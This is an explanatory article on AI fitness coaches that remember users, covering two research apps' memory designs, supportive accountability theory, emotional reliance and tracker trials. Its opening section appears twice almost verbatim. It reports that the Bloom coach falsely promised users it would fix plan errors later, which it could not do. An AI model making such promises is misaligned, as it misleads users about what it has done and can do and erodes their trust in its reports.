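# AI fitness coaches that remember their users: accountability and emotional reliance

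## Step counters, AI coaches and what it means for software to remember

Pedometers, watches that log runs and phone apps that chart daily steps are all counters. They record and display activity but do not interpret it or converse with the user. People use them to keep track of their own behaviour, a practice called self-monitoring that can also be done with a pencil and a wall calendar.

An AI coach is software that talks with a user about exercise, helps make a plan and follows up on it. Earlier automated coaches worked from fixed rules and templates. Most newer coaches run on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to the text it receives. They can therefore respond to situations that templates don't cover, such as a change of work shift that rules out morning runs. Some also keep a record of what the user tells them and bring it up days or weeks later.

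Cross-session memory is information from earlier conversations or activity that a system stores and uses in later ones. It lets a coach with a note about a user's bad knee propose a plan that spares the knee. It also changes how users see the software. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford coaching app that users said felt like a person, partly because of its references to past conversations, its bee avatar and its gentle tone. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a user of another research coach called it "genuine because it remembered what I had said to it".

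This social effect connects fitness coaches with companion AI, meaning any conversational system that a person uses for an ongoing, friend-like relationship, whether or not its makers intended that. An exercise coach can therefore become a companion for one user and remain a scheduling tool for another. The worry about companions is emotional reliance, which means turning to a system for comfort or motivation so much that its absence distresses the user or it displaces other people. A user can enjoy an encouraging message before a run without being reliant, but one who cannot face the run when the app is down probably is reliant, as is one who has stopped calling a running partner because the app is easier company.

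### How a coach remembers

A language model does not retain last week's chat. Each time the user sends a message, the app assembles a block of text, called the context, from which the model generates its reply. The context holds the developers' instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the developers chose to include. To make a coach remember, developers have to save something from old conversations and put it into the context of new ones. Two research teams made quite different choices about what to save and how much of it to put back.

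Bloom is an iPhone app with a coach named Beebo, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A new user has an opening conversation about goals, past experience and obstacles, and agrees on a plan for the week. Check-ins follow weekly, and the user can chat at any other time. Jörke and colleagues gave Beebo the simplest memory that would do the job:

1. When a conversation ends, the app has the model write a summary of it.
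2. The app stamps the summary with the date and time and stores it.
3. In every later conversation, the app puts all the stored summaries into the context.

Bloom does not select among the summaries, and it did not need to in a four-week study. Even for people who chatted every day, the memory stayed under 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is at most about 125 tokens per conversation, or somewhat under a hundred words. At that rate, a year of daily chats would take about 45,000 tokens, which GPT-4o could still accept, though nobody ran Bloom for that long. The Stanford team acknowledges that a more sophisticated memory might have worked better.

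Li and colleagues, at Columbia University and Sony, built a coach that people used through WhatsApp, also on GPT-4o, with a short session every 48 hours. They wanted to keep the context small, because models can get worse at following instructions as it grows. Their memory therefore works by search:

1. The user replies to a reminder with a preset message, and the model condenses the previous conversation into bullet points about the user.
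2. The software converts the summaries into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and files them with their dates in an index. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the index allows a search by meaning.
3. The model receives the summaries of the last three sessions and suggests a topic for the new one.
4. The software searches the index for material close to that topic and retrieves the three to five most relevant points.
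5. The topic and the retrieved points go into the context, together with the last session's summary and the user's current action plan.

The coach then asks how the past two days have been, whether the user managed the agreed activity and how it felt. Sessions take place every 48 hours, so the three summaries that set the topic reach back about six days. An older remark comes back only if it matches the selected topic. Bloom keeps the same remark in the context of every conversation for as long as the person uses the app.

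Neither team tested its coach with the memory switched off. The Stanford comparison removed the language model altogether, and the Columbia study compared three versions of the coach that differed in how empathetic they sounded but had the same memory.

### Sensor history and remembered conversation

A coach connected to a watch can draw on two kinds of record. The first is sensor history, such as steps, heart rate and minutes of exercise. A step counter has this too, often going back years. The second is remembered conversation, which is what the user has told the coach. Only this record can show that a week went badly because of a sick child.

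Bloom adds conversation summaries to the model's context automatically, but the model has to request watch data during a chat. Each request specifies the kind of data, the date and whether to total it by day, week or month. The phone then runs the query and returns the result as text. Jörke and colleagues found that the model rarely made these requests unprompted, so Beebo could hold a conversation using full notes on a user's motives without checking their latest heart rate data.

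The Columbia coach had no sensor feed. Participants entered their average step counts on a form after each chat, and some wanted the coach connected to their step data so that it could mention yesterday's total and suggest matching it. The coach also had a memory made up of ratings instead of text. Users who reported stress received one of 23 short relaxation or mood exercises and rated how well it worked, and the software used the ratings to choose the next one.

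Step logs and records of what users said both count as cross-session memory once a coach uses them in later conversations, but evidence that one helps is poor evidence that the other does. A step counter with notifications could congratulate someone on 10,000 steps using only the log and a template. If people exercise more with a coach that reads their watch, that result doesn't show whether remembering what they said made any difference.

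### The same three weeks, seen twice

An invented example illustrates the difference. Nadia plans three 30-minute runs a week. In the first week she does all three, and her knee aches after the last. On Monday of the second week she tells her coach the knee is sore, and she does no workouts until the following Monday. In the third week she takes two 25-minute walks, reports that the knee is fine on flat ground and says she wants to be running again by the end of the month.

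| Week | What a counter displays | What a coach with memory could raise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 workouts, 90 minutes | Congratulations on a full week, and a question about how the runs felt |
| 2 | 0 workouts, 0 minutes, streak back to zero | On Wednesday, a question about the knee and an offer to swap the run for something gentler |
| 3 | 2 workouts, 50 minutes | Credit for walking on a recovering knee, and a proposal for one short, flat run in view of her end-of-month aim |

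Every figure on the counter is correct, but someone who saw only 90, 0 and 50 minutes would have as much reason to suspect boredom as injury. In a year, Nadia herself might not remember which it was.

A third possibility, between the two columns, is a coach that can read the watch but keeps nothing from past chats. It could remark on the empty week and ask what happened. Nadia would then explain about her knee, and have to explain again at the next session. With a coach that does remember past chats, much of what people would notice is not having to repeat themselves.

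Of the two research designs, Bloom's would include a dated note about the knee in the context of every later conversation. Columbia's would use the note to help set the topic for about six days, and after that would use it only if the search found it.

### Stale injuries, wrong summaries and repetition

Suppose two months have passed and Nadia's knee has healed, but the old note is still in storage. Whether the coach stops asking about the knee depends on whether she mentioned the recovery, whether a summary recorded it and whether the model gives the newer note more weight. Something close to this happened in the Columbia study. A participant who had recovered from an ankle injury told the coach to stop treating it as an obstacle, but the system failed to update. Li and colleagues attributed such inconsistencies to the model receiving only part of the history. Search by meaning probably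 does not help, since "my ankle hurts" and "my ankle is better" are about the same subject, and similarity alone does not favor the later one.

A wrong summary is harder to catch. If the model had condensed Nadia's complaint to "has a knee condition, avoids running", later conversations would start from that summary instead of her own words. The coach might suggest walks for months, and she could easily mistake this for sensible caution. She would be unlikely to trace the mistake unless the app let her read its notes.

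A good memory can also make repetition worse. One Bloom user complained that the coach would "heavily rely on what I had just said" and repeat it back. Jörke and colleagues included the last ten notifications in the instructions for each new one and told the model to vary them, but this was evidently not enough, because some users still found them repetitive.

Other lapses come from information that nobody thought to store or supply. The Columbia coach did not receive the day of the week, so it urged one participant to take stretching breaks from a desk all weekend. Beebo sometimes made errors when editing a plan, then told the user it would fix the problem later, which it could not do. This last fault seems to me the most likely to mislead people, because a coach that brings up last week's conversation gives them good reason to expect it to keep its promises too.

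## Step counters, AI coaches and what it means for software to remember

Pedometers, watches that log runs and phone apps that chart daily steps are all counters. They record and display activity but don't interpret the figures or converse with the user. People use them to keep track of their own behaviour, a practice called self-monitoring that can also be done with a pencil and a wall calendar.

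An AI coach is software that talks with a user about exercise, helps make a plan and follows up on it. Earlier automated coaches worked from fixed rules and templates. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, so they can respond to remarks a template wouldn't cover, such as a user saying that a new work shift rules out morning runs. Some also record what the user tells them and bring it up days or weeks later.

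That record is cross-session memory, which is information from earlier conversations or activity that a system stores and uses in later ones. A coach with a note about a bad knee can propose a plan that spares the knee. Memory also changes how the software comes across to users. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford coaching app whose users said that its references to past conversations, bee avatar and non-judgmental tone helped make it feel like a person. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a user of another research coach called it "genuine because it remembered what I had said to it".

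This social effect connects fitness coaches with companion AI, meaning a conversational system that a person uses for an ongoing, friend-like relationship, whether or not its makers intended that. The same exercise coach can therefore become a companion for one user and remain a scheduling tool for another. The worry about companions is emotional reliance, which means turning to a system for comfort or motivation so much that the user is distressed without it or it displaces other people. Liking an encouraging message before a run is not emotional reliance, but being unable to face the run when the app is down probably is, and so is no longer calling a running partner because the app is easier company.

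### How a coach remembers

A language model does not retain last week's chat. Each time the user sends a message, the app gives the model a block of text called the context, and the model generates its reply from that. The context contains the developers' instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the developers chose to include. To make a coach remember, developers have to save something from old conversations and add it to the context of new ones. They must decide what to save and how much of it to add, and two research teams made quite different choices.

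Bloom is an iPhone app with a coach named Beebo, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A new user has an opening conversation about goals, past experience and obstacles, and agrees on a plan for the week. Check-ins follow weekly, and the user can chat at any other time. Jörke and colleagues gave Beebo a very simple memory:

1. When a conversation ends, the app has the model write a summary of it.
2. The app stamps the summary with the date and time and stores it.
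3. In every later conversation, the app puts all the stored summaries into the context.

The system does not select among the summaries, and at this scale it did not need to. Even for people who chatted every day of the four-week study, the memory stayed under 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is at most about 125 tokens, or just under a hundred words, per conversation. At the same rate, a year of daily chats would fill about 45,000 tokens, which GPT-4o could still accept, though the study did not test a memory that long. The Stanford team concedes that a more sophisticated memory might have worked better.

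Li and colleagues, at Columbia University and Sony, built a coach that people used through WhatsApp, also on GPT-4o, with a short session every 48 hours. They wanted to keep the context small, because models can get worse at following instructions as it grows. Their memory therefore works by search:

1. The user replies to a reminder with a preset message, and the model condenses the previous conversation into bullet points about the user.
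2. The software converts the summaries into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and files them with their dates in an index. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the index allows a search by meaning.
3. The model receives the summaries of the last three sessions and suggests a topic for the new one.
4. The software searches the index for material close to that topic and retrieves the three to five most relevant points.
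5. The topic and the retrieved points go into the context, together with the last session's summary and the user's current action plan.

The coach then asks how the past two days have been, whether the user managed the agreed activity and how it felt. Sessions are 48 hours apart, so the three summaries that set the topic cover about the last six days. An older remark comes up again only if it matches the topic the model has selected. In Bloom, the same remark stays in the context of every conversation for as long as the person uses the app.

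Neither team compared its coach with a version that lacked only the memory. The comparison version in the Stanford study had no language model, and the Columbia study varied how empathetic the coach sounded but kept the same memory in all three versions.

### Sensor history and remembered conversation

An AI coach connected to a watch can draw on both sensor history and remembered conversation. Sensor history is what devices have measured, such as steps, heart rate and minutes of exercise. A step counter has this too, often going back years. Remembered conversation is what the user has told the coach, and usually only this record would show that a week went badly because a child was sick.

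Bloom adds the conversation summaries to the context automatically, but the model has to request watch data during a chat, specifying the kind of data, the date and whether to group the figures by day, week or month. The phone then runs the query and returns the result as text. Jörke and colleagues found that the model rarely made such requests unprompted, so Beebo could hold a conversation with full notes on a user's motives but without recent heart rate data.

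The Columbia coach received no sensor data. Participants entered their average step counts on a form after each chat, and in exit interviews they suggested giving the coach their step data so that it could mention yesterday's total and encourage them to match it. The coach also had a memory made up of ratings instead of words. Users who reported stress received one of 23 short stress-relief exercises and rated how well it worked, and the software used the ratings to choose the next one.

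Step logs and records of what users said both count as cross-session memory once a coach uses them in later conversations, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A step counter with notifications could congratulate someone on reaching 10,000 steps using only the step log and a template. If people exercise more with a coach that reads their watch, that doesn't show whether remembering what they said made any difference.

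### The same three weeks, seen twice

Nadia, an invented user, plans three 30-minute runs a week. In the first week she does all three, and her knee aches after the last. On Monday of the second week she tells her coach the knee is sore, and she does no workouts that week. In the third week she takes two 25-minute walks, reports that the knee is fine on flat ground and says she wants to be running again by the end of the month.

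| Week | What a counter displays | What a coach with memory could raise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 workouts, 90 minutes | Congratulations on a full week, and a question about how the runs felt |
| 2 | 0 workouts, 0 minutes, streak back to zero | On Wednesday, a question about the knee and an offer to swap the run for something gentler |
| 3 | 2 workouts, 50 minutes | Credit for walking on a recovering knee, and a proposal for one short, flat run in view of her end-of-month aim |

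The counter's figures are all correct, but someone who saw only 90, 0 and 50 minutes would have as much reason to suspect boredom as injury. In a year, Nadia herself might not remember which it was.

A third kind of coach, between the two columns, can read the watch but keeps nothing from past chats. It could remark on the empty week and ask what happened. Nadia would explain about her knee, and at the next session she would have to explain again. Much of the difference she would notice with a coach that remembers is not having to repeat herself.

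The two research designs would also handle the knee differently. Bloom's would include a dated note about it in the context of every later conversation. Columbia's would use the note to help set the topic for about six days, and after that only if the search retrieved it.

### Stale injuries, wrong summaries and repetition

Suppose two months have passed and Nadia's knee has healed, but the old note is still in storage. The coach will stop asking about the knee only if a later summary recorded the recovery and the model gives that summary more weight than the old note. Something similar happened in the Columbia study, where a participant who had recovered from an ankle injury told the coach to stop treating it as an obstacle, and the system failed to update. Li and colleagues attributed such inconsistencies to the model receiving only part of the history. Search by meaning probably does not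 help here, since "my ankle hurts" and "my ankle is better" are about the same subject, and similarity alone gives no reason to prefer the later one.

A wrong summary is harder to catch. If the model had condensed Nadia's complaint to "has a knee condition, avoids running", later conversations would start from that summary instead of her own words. The coach might propose walks for months, and she could easily take this for sensible caution. She would be unlikely to trace the mistake unless the app let her read its notes.

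A good memory can also make a coach more repetitive. One Bloom user complained that the coach would "heavily rely on what I had just said" and repeat it back. Some users also found the notifications repetitive, although Jörke and colleagues had included the last ten notifications in the instructions for each new one and told the model to vary them.

Other lapses occur because the developers did not give the coach certain information or because it lacks certain abilities. The Columbia coach did not receive the day of the week, so it suggested stretching breaks to one participant throughout a weekend spent away from any desk. Beebo sometimes made errors when it edited a plan and then told the user that it would fix the problem later, which it could not do. Such a false promise is especially easy to believe when the coach has just brought up last week's conversation.

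### Coaches on the market in late 2026

Coaches with memory have moved from research into consumer products. In spring 2026 Google replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health, which includes a coach that runs on the company's Gemini models. Google offers the coach in 37 countries to adults who have a Fitbit or Pixel Watch and pay for a Premium subscription. According to Google, the coach uses steps, sleep, heart rate, past conversations and any medical records the user has linked, and it automatically saves information that users share.

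It is less clear how much of that memory users can inspect. Google said users of the older Fitbit app could open and erase a list of "Coach Notes", which covered such things as past injuries and favourite exercises. In Google Health, users can read and delete their conversations. But in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, Bhatia (2026) found no screen that showed what the coach had retained, after a single question about bedtime supplements had become a near-nightly topic.

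Google has kept changing the product. An August update let users hide the coach, as TechRadar reported in *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*. Version 5.12 began to reach phones on 6 November. It gives subscribers personalised summaries of their progress through a fitness plan, McNeal (2026) reports in *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking*. Subscribers can also log a pregnancy by telling the coach, which then takes it into account in later conversations.

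WHOOP, which sells a screenless fitness tracker, lets users see what its coach remembers about them. A feature called My Memory sorts this information into seven categories: goals, identity, lifestyle, preferences, events, health history and mood. Users can add, edit or remove single entries, or turn the memory off. On paper, WHOOP also addresses the stale-injury problem by keeping temporary matters, such as a past illness, as background without actively coaching on them.

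## Why being remembered might make people exercise

People tend to drop out of online health programmes, but fewer do when somebody phones or emails to ask how things are going. To explain this, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) argue in *Supportive Accountability* that people stick with a programme when they have to answer to a coach they see as trustworthy, benevolent and expert. Accountability here means the expectation that one may have to explain what one did or failed to do.

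Being checked on doesn't have to feel like an interrogation. *Web-Based Health Coaching for Spinal Cord Injury* quotes a client whose human coach asked about the week's goals and added, "I'll check up on you in the next week or in two weeks". The client said this made the next conversation more interesting. A coach who forgets the goals can't keep that promise, so this kind of accountability is relevant to software that remembers its users.

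Mohr and colleagues drew on organisational psychology, motivation theory and studies of how people communicate through computers to build their model. They called it a best guess because nobody had tested its components in treatment. The model also covers only whether people use a programme, for example by logging in and completing modules. Someone could open an exercise app every morning without doing the exercise it prescribes.

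### What the model requires

Clients have to know what the coach expects and why, and they should have a say in it. The model also favours expectations about process (what the client does) over those about outcomes. Three walks a week are within a client's control, but losing two kilos by March may not be. In the research that Mohr and colleagues reviewed, holding people accountable for process fairly consistently increased the target behaviour, while holding them accountable for outcomes mostly lowered adherence and increased distress.

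Coach and client should agree on all this beforehand. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they did instead of reflecting on it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement or choice. He said the useful kind requires an audience people respect and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A coach with a good memory could easily apply that pressure. Saying "On Monday you planned three runs" might start a useful talk about what got in the way, or just produce an excuse.

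The model also predicts that a coach will help most people, but not those who are motivated enough to manage without one or those who will drop out whatever the support. Even for those it helps, Mohr and colleagues expect a point beyond which more support adds nothing or does harm. A person who is struggling may welcome a weekly check, but one who has exercised regularly for months may see it as control or as doubt about their ability.

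People who communicate by text often form strong and flattering impressions of each other without seeing a face or hearing a voice, especially when they expect further contact. They also disclose more than they would face to face. These impressions are fragile, because a cold message can do more damage in text than in person, and people may read a slow reply as a lack of affection. These findings are about people writing to each other. A chatbot replies within seconds, but it does so for everyone, so its speed doesn't show that it cares about the user.

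Researchers have often used the supportive accountability model but rarely tested it. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies, 22 of which explicitly used the model. All but one of the 22 described ways to make users accountable, but 14 did not explicitly describe any way to encourage a bond. The reviewers also reported that no study used an instrument to measure accountability. That is not quite right, because at least two of them asked participants about it.

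Two studies differ on whether phone support increases accountability. Chhabria, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *The Assessment of Supportive Accountability in Adults Seeking Obesity Treatment*, used data from 80 adults in a six-month weight-loss trial. Those who had digital trackers and regular phone calls scored higher on supportive accountability than those who had only the trackers or only traditional tools such as paper food records. But Dennison, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?*, found no significant difference in how accountable people felt, whether they had phone coaching or only a website. Many participants had dropped out, so the comparison was weak. The researchers also suggested that the website, with its weekly feedback and human tone, may have made people feel accountable by itself.

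### Which conditions software can meet

Software can easily set clear, process-based expectations in advance. An app can tell users on the first day that it will ask every Sunday whether they took their three walks, and then do so. Human coaches sometimes do little more than this. In *Turning Good Intentions Into Actions by Using the Health Action Process Approach*, trained psychologists followed the model to coach people through an online depression-prevention programme. Only 6 of 101 participants requested feedback, and the coaches spent most of their time checking whether people had completed modules and sending reminders. An app could do those tasks, though people might take its reminders less seriously.

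Involving the client in setting goals is harder. The Stanford team behind Bloom interviewed 12 health experts and 10 potential users, and one of its resulting design principles was that clients should take ownership of their health, according to Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset*. But *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) cites research in which language models worked against this by pushing people towards action too early and giving generic or directive replies to people who were unsure. An AI coach may therefore give a workout plan to a user who is still deciding whether to exercise.

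Under the model, coaches should also tie expectations to the client's larger aims, which memory directly helps them do. Nadia's coach, for instance, could present a dull walk as a step towards running again by the end of the month. Goals are also known to lead people to do the minimum that counts. Memory could help with this too, but a coach would probably learn that a user had spent ten listless minutes on a treadmill only if the user admitted it.

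Monitoring requires an explanation, the client's agreement and no threat of bad consequences. For step data, a setup screen can adequately explain the monitoring and ask for agreement. Agreeing to be remembered means less when users cannot see what the software has kept. Google's coach, for example, did not show Bhatia a list of its notes.

The accountability model also includes conditions on the coach. A language model can show expertise by answering questions well, but bringing up an ankle injury that healed weeks ago undermines that impression. Reciprocity means that the client gets definable benefits in return for doing the work, and a plan and prompt answers could count. Trustworthiness and benevolence are more awkward because the accountability model concerns how clients see the coach, so software could in principle meet these conditions by seeming to care.

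### Owing an account to something that does not care

A person who skips a run may feel that they have let a trainer down. Software has no hopes for them to disappoint, which raises the question of whether they can be accountable to it. Mohr and colleagues held that accountability requires the presence of "another human being", in person or at a distance. They accepted that automated reminders improve adherence but cited evidence that human support improves it considerably more.

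Experiments on cheating support the objection. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked people to toss a coin ten times in private, where nobody could catch them lying, and paid them according to the results they reported. The estimated cheating rate was 7.6% among people who reported by phone to a person and 23.4% among those who filled in an online form. Cheating was almost as common among those who reported to an automated system that used recordings of the experimenters' voices. The researchers suggest that people care less about what a machine might think of them. If so, users may also find it easier to tell an app that they went for a run when they didn't.

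The outcome can change when a lie is detectable. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), people reported a random draw and earned more money for higher numbers, knowing that a human or a machine might check the report and impose a penalty. People cheated more under the machine when the rules for checking were ambiguous, but the amount of cheating did not differ significantly when the rules were transparent. A coach that reads the user's watch, and tells the user so, resembles the transparent machine. The WhatsApp coach from Columbia relied on step counts that users typed in, so it is closer to the coin toss, except that its users had no money to gain by lying.

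The usual reply to the objection is that people respond socially to computers whether or not it makes sense to. This theory, known as "computers are social actors", dates from the early 1990s. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* describes some of the classic findings: people preferred computers that flattered them, and they cooperated more with a computer assigned to their colour team. On this view, accountability requires only a sense that something is present and responding.

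Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original study in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots still qualify as emerging technology and have stronger social cues than desktop computers did. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes an extension of the theory in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. If so, accountability to an AI coach could fade as such coaches become ordinary, and a four-week study would not detect that.

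A more direct test comes from career coaching. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to one of three ways of setting goals. One group talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and a control group only typed in their goals. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants how much progress they had made and analysed the answers of 323.

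People who had talked to Leon felt more accountable than those who had answered the questionnaire, by 0.43 standard deviations, but they reported hardly more progress (3.45 against 3.34 on a seven-point scale). Leon's lead over the control group, which scored 3.02, was statistically significant, but its lead over the questionnaire was not. Schimpf and colleagues estimated that, compared with the questionnaire, Leon raised reported progress by 0.15 points through greater accountability (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31). This is weaker support than the paper's title suggests, because the trial randomised who used the chatbot, not how accountable they felt, and people who feel accountable may be the sort who make progress anyway. Leon's users also wrote much more specific goals, which could have helped them.

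The results may be biased against Leon. People in the questionnaire group had to spend at least 20 minutes on it, and they made up 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session, so those who stayed may have been unusually determined.

The trial answers part of the objection by showing that people can feel accountable to software. They felt accountable after a single conversation, before Leon had any past session to remember, so the prospect of a follow-up may have been enough. Across all three groups, average felt accountability fell from 3.51 to 3.13 in two weeks. A coach may have to return and recall the goals to sustain that feeling, but Schimpf and colleagues did not test this.

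### Working alliance

Psychotherapists have long studied the working alliance, which is the bond between client and coach and their agreement on goals and tasks. It overlaps with supportive accountability, but either can exist without the other. A runner may follow a gruff club trainer's instructions without liking him, because the trainer knows the sport and means well. Mohr and colleagues therefore treat the bond as probably strengthening accountability but not required for it. Memory could help with both parts of the alliance. A client and coach can hardly keep agreeing on tasks that one of them has forgotten, and a shared history may make the coach more likeable.

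Butryn, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Coach access to digital self-monitoring data*, enrolled 322 people in a weight-loss programme with human coaches and asked them all to track their weight, activity and food every day. A random half had coaches who could see the data. After 12 weeks, this half felt more supportive accountability and had lost slightly more weight (6.2% of body weight against 5.3%), but working alliance scores did not differ significantly between the halves. Physical activity did not differ significantly either, which limits how far the result applies to fitness coaches.

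### One's own motives and outside pressure

Self-determination theory, a widely used account of motivation, places motives on a scale from acting under pressure to acting for one's own reasons. Nadia might run because her insurer pays her to, because she would feel guilty otherwise, because she values being fit or because she enjoys it. Payment and guilt are controlled motives, while valuing fitness and enjoying running are autonomous ones. Behaviour based on autonomous motives tends to last longer. People move towards these motives when they feel free to choose, competent and connected to others.

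An outside monitor could push them the other way. If Nadia comes to run because the coach will ask about it on Sunday, she may stop when the coach stops asking. She may also need the coach to run at all, which is one form of emotional reliance. The scale that Chhabria and colleagues developed gives some reason for concern. It includes statements about letting other people down by missing exercise goals, and higher scores had modest correlations with external motivation (0.34) and social pressure to lose weight (0.23). These results suggest that feeling accountable partly involves feeling pressured. Kwok and colleagues describe a gentler kind, autonomous accountability, in which people endorse the expectations as their own.

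Studies disagree on whether tracking by a machine feels more controlling than tracking by a person. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found in five experiments that people were more willing to accept workplace tracking by technology alone, because they expected it to be less judgemental and to leave them more autonomy. In proto.life's *Employee Work Tracking is on the Rise* (2021), Raveendhran says people resent a partner who tells them "Hey, you've been sitting too long, take a walk", but welcome the same prompt from a device. However, *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that people under algorithmic surveillance felt less autonomy than people under human surveillance and criticised it more. In two experiments, they also did worse at generating ideas.

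The studies measured different things, which may explain some of the conflict. Raveendhran and Fast asked whether people would agree to tracking, whereas Schlund and Zitek mostly examined reactions to surveillance that people had experienced or imagined. Purpose also matters, because the loss of autonomy was smaller when the stated aim was to help people develop instead of to evaluate them. A fitness coach can usually claim that aim. But if people accept devices because devices do not judge, a coach that makes them feel accountable by seeming like a person may lose that advantage.

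In the Leon trial, Schimpf and colleagues measured how far people pursued their goals for their own reasons. They found no sign of the feared shift in motives, as the chatbot neither raised nor lowered this measure compared with the other two groups. That is mildly reassuring about the effect of one conversation, but it is little evidence about the effect of weekly questions over a year.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

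If people exercise more with a coach that remembers them, it might be because they expect to answer to it for skipped runs. It might instead be because the coach's advice fits them better. The note about Nadia's knee would then help by producing a plan she can follow, even if she doesn't care what the coach thinks. Or the benefit might come from self-monitoring alone, in which case tracking runs on a wall calendar would work nearly as well.

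The weight-loss trial shows how hard these explanations are to separate. *Long-term efficacy of sharing digital self-monitoring in a behavioral weight loss program* (Butryn, Upman and colleagues, 2026) reports that after two years, people whose coaches saw their data had lost an average of 9.0% of their weight, compared with 6.6% for the rest. Coaches who see the data can hold people to account, but they can also give better advice. Participants had also tracked their food and activity slightly more often when coaches could see the records, so self-monitoring may have contributed. Sharing the data with fellow group members, or with a friend or relative, made no significant difference to weight, so being watched is evidently not enough by itself. The watcher may need to be an expert, as the accountability model holds, or to turn the data into advice.

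A cleaner test would compare two versions of one AI coach, with the same language model, tone, check-in schedule and access to the watch. One version would keep its record of past conversations and the other would start afresh each time. The explanations make different predictions about what happens without the record:

| Explanation | Exercise with memory off | If users wrongly believe memory is still on | Who loses most |
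|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability to the coach | Falls, along with felt accountability | Holds up until the coach's ignorance shows | People who need an outside push |
| Better-fitted advice | Falls, even if felt accountability does not | Falls just the same | People with injuries, irregular shifts or other complications |
| Self-monitoring alone | Stays the same, provided people keep tracking | Stays the same | Nobody |

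A fall in exercise would suggest that self-monitoring isn't the whole explanation, but it wouldn't distinguish accountability from better advice. To test that, researchers could add one coach that uses its notes to tailor each user's plan but never mentions them, and another that mentions what users promised last week but gives everyone the same plan. Users of the second coach should exercise more than users of the first if accountability is what works, and less if better advice is.

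Some accountability would remain with the coach's memory turned off, because a coach that can read the user's watch can still detect a missed run, though it would have no record of the user's promise to do it. Comparing results with memory on and off could therefore understate how much accountability matters. People might also track their exercise less once the coach stops remembering, so researchers would have to measure tracking as well. If self-determination theory is right about outside monitors, some regular exercisers should do at least as well without the memory.

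Comparing an AI coach with a step counter cannot show whether being remembered makes people exercise more, because the two also differ in conversation and advice. Trials of relational agents, programs designed to build a social bond with users, usually change several social features together. Researchers have switched memory on and off in an experiment, but not in a fitness coach.

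## Trials of step counters and earlier automated coaches

Step counters are cheap and work fairly well without storing anything their users say, so a coach that remembers its users has to do better to justify its cost. In recent reviews, people who received a pedometer or activity tracker walked 1,000 to 1,300 more steps a day than people in comparison groups, which is about ten minutes of extra walking.

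The umbrella review *Wearable Devices to Improve Physical Activity and Reduce Sedentary Behaviour* covers 51 systematic reviews and 302 separate studies of trackers. *Physical activity interventions for older adults* reports a moderate-quality meta-analysis in which wearables added 1,297 steps a day (95% confidence interval 817 to 1,753). For people with coronary artery disease, *Benefits of wearable-based cardiac rehabilitation interventions in secondary prevention* puts the gain at 1,060 steps (650 to 1,460), based on 11 studies.

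Results vary widely around these averages. *Interventions Using Wearable Physical Activity Trackers Among Adults With Cardiometabolic Conditions* pools 34 studies with 3,793 participants and finds an average gain of 0.72 standard deviations over about 15 weeks. But its prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, runs from −0.72 to 2.16, so a new tracker programme could plausibly do nothing, or even do harm. Pedometer programmes were associated with more activity in that analysis, while those using accelerometers and fitness trackers were not. A smaller review of older adults found the reverse, so it seems doubtful that a more advanced sensor makes much difference.

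Adding more support to a tracker doesn't reliably add steps either. In the coronary review, trackers alone were associated with 1,850 extra steps a day, while programmes that combined trackers with other components were associated with only 570. The reviewers' sensitivity analyses cast doubt on that difference, and the combined programmes may have served patients who found walking harder. Still, it would be rash to assume that any coaching added to a tracker will increase the gain.

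People tend to stop using trackers, which a coach might help prevent. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of chatbots on lifestyle behaviours* (Singh, Olds and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that people use wearables less and less in the two years after a short programme. A coach could therefore be worth having even if it added nothing in the first month, as long as people were still walking more a year later.

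### Goals, records and reporting to someone

Step counters probably work by letting people compare their activity with their goals. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, pooled 138 studies with 19,951 participants. Each study randomly assigned people to a programme encouraging them to monitor their progress or to a control group. The programmes improved results by 0.40 standard deviations on average, and by 0.59 in studies of physical activity.

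Someone without a target can't easily judge a count of 6,000 steps. Harkin and colleagues found larger effects in programmes that combined monitoring with goal setting, action planning or immediate feedback on behaviour. Prompting people to review their goals made no significant difference, which is slightly discouraging for designs that use a coach's memory mainly to bring up last week's goals.

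The effect also depends on what people monitor. Monitoring a behaviour changed it by 0.79 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight. Monitoring outcomes improved them but did not reliably change any particular behaviour. Counting runs is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to run more, even if the eventual aim is to lose weight.

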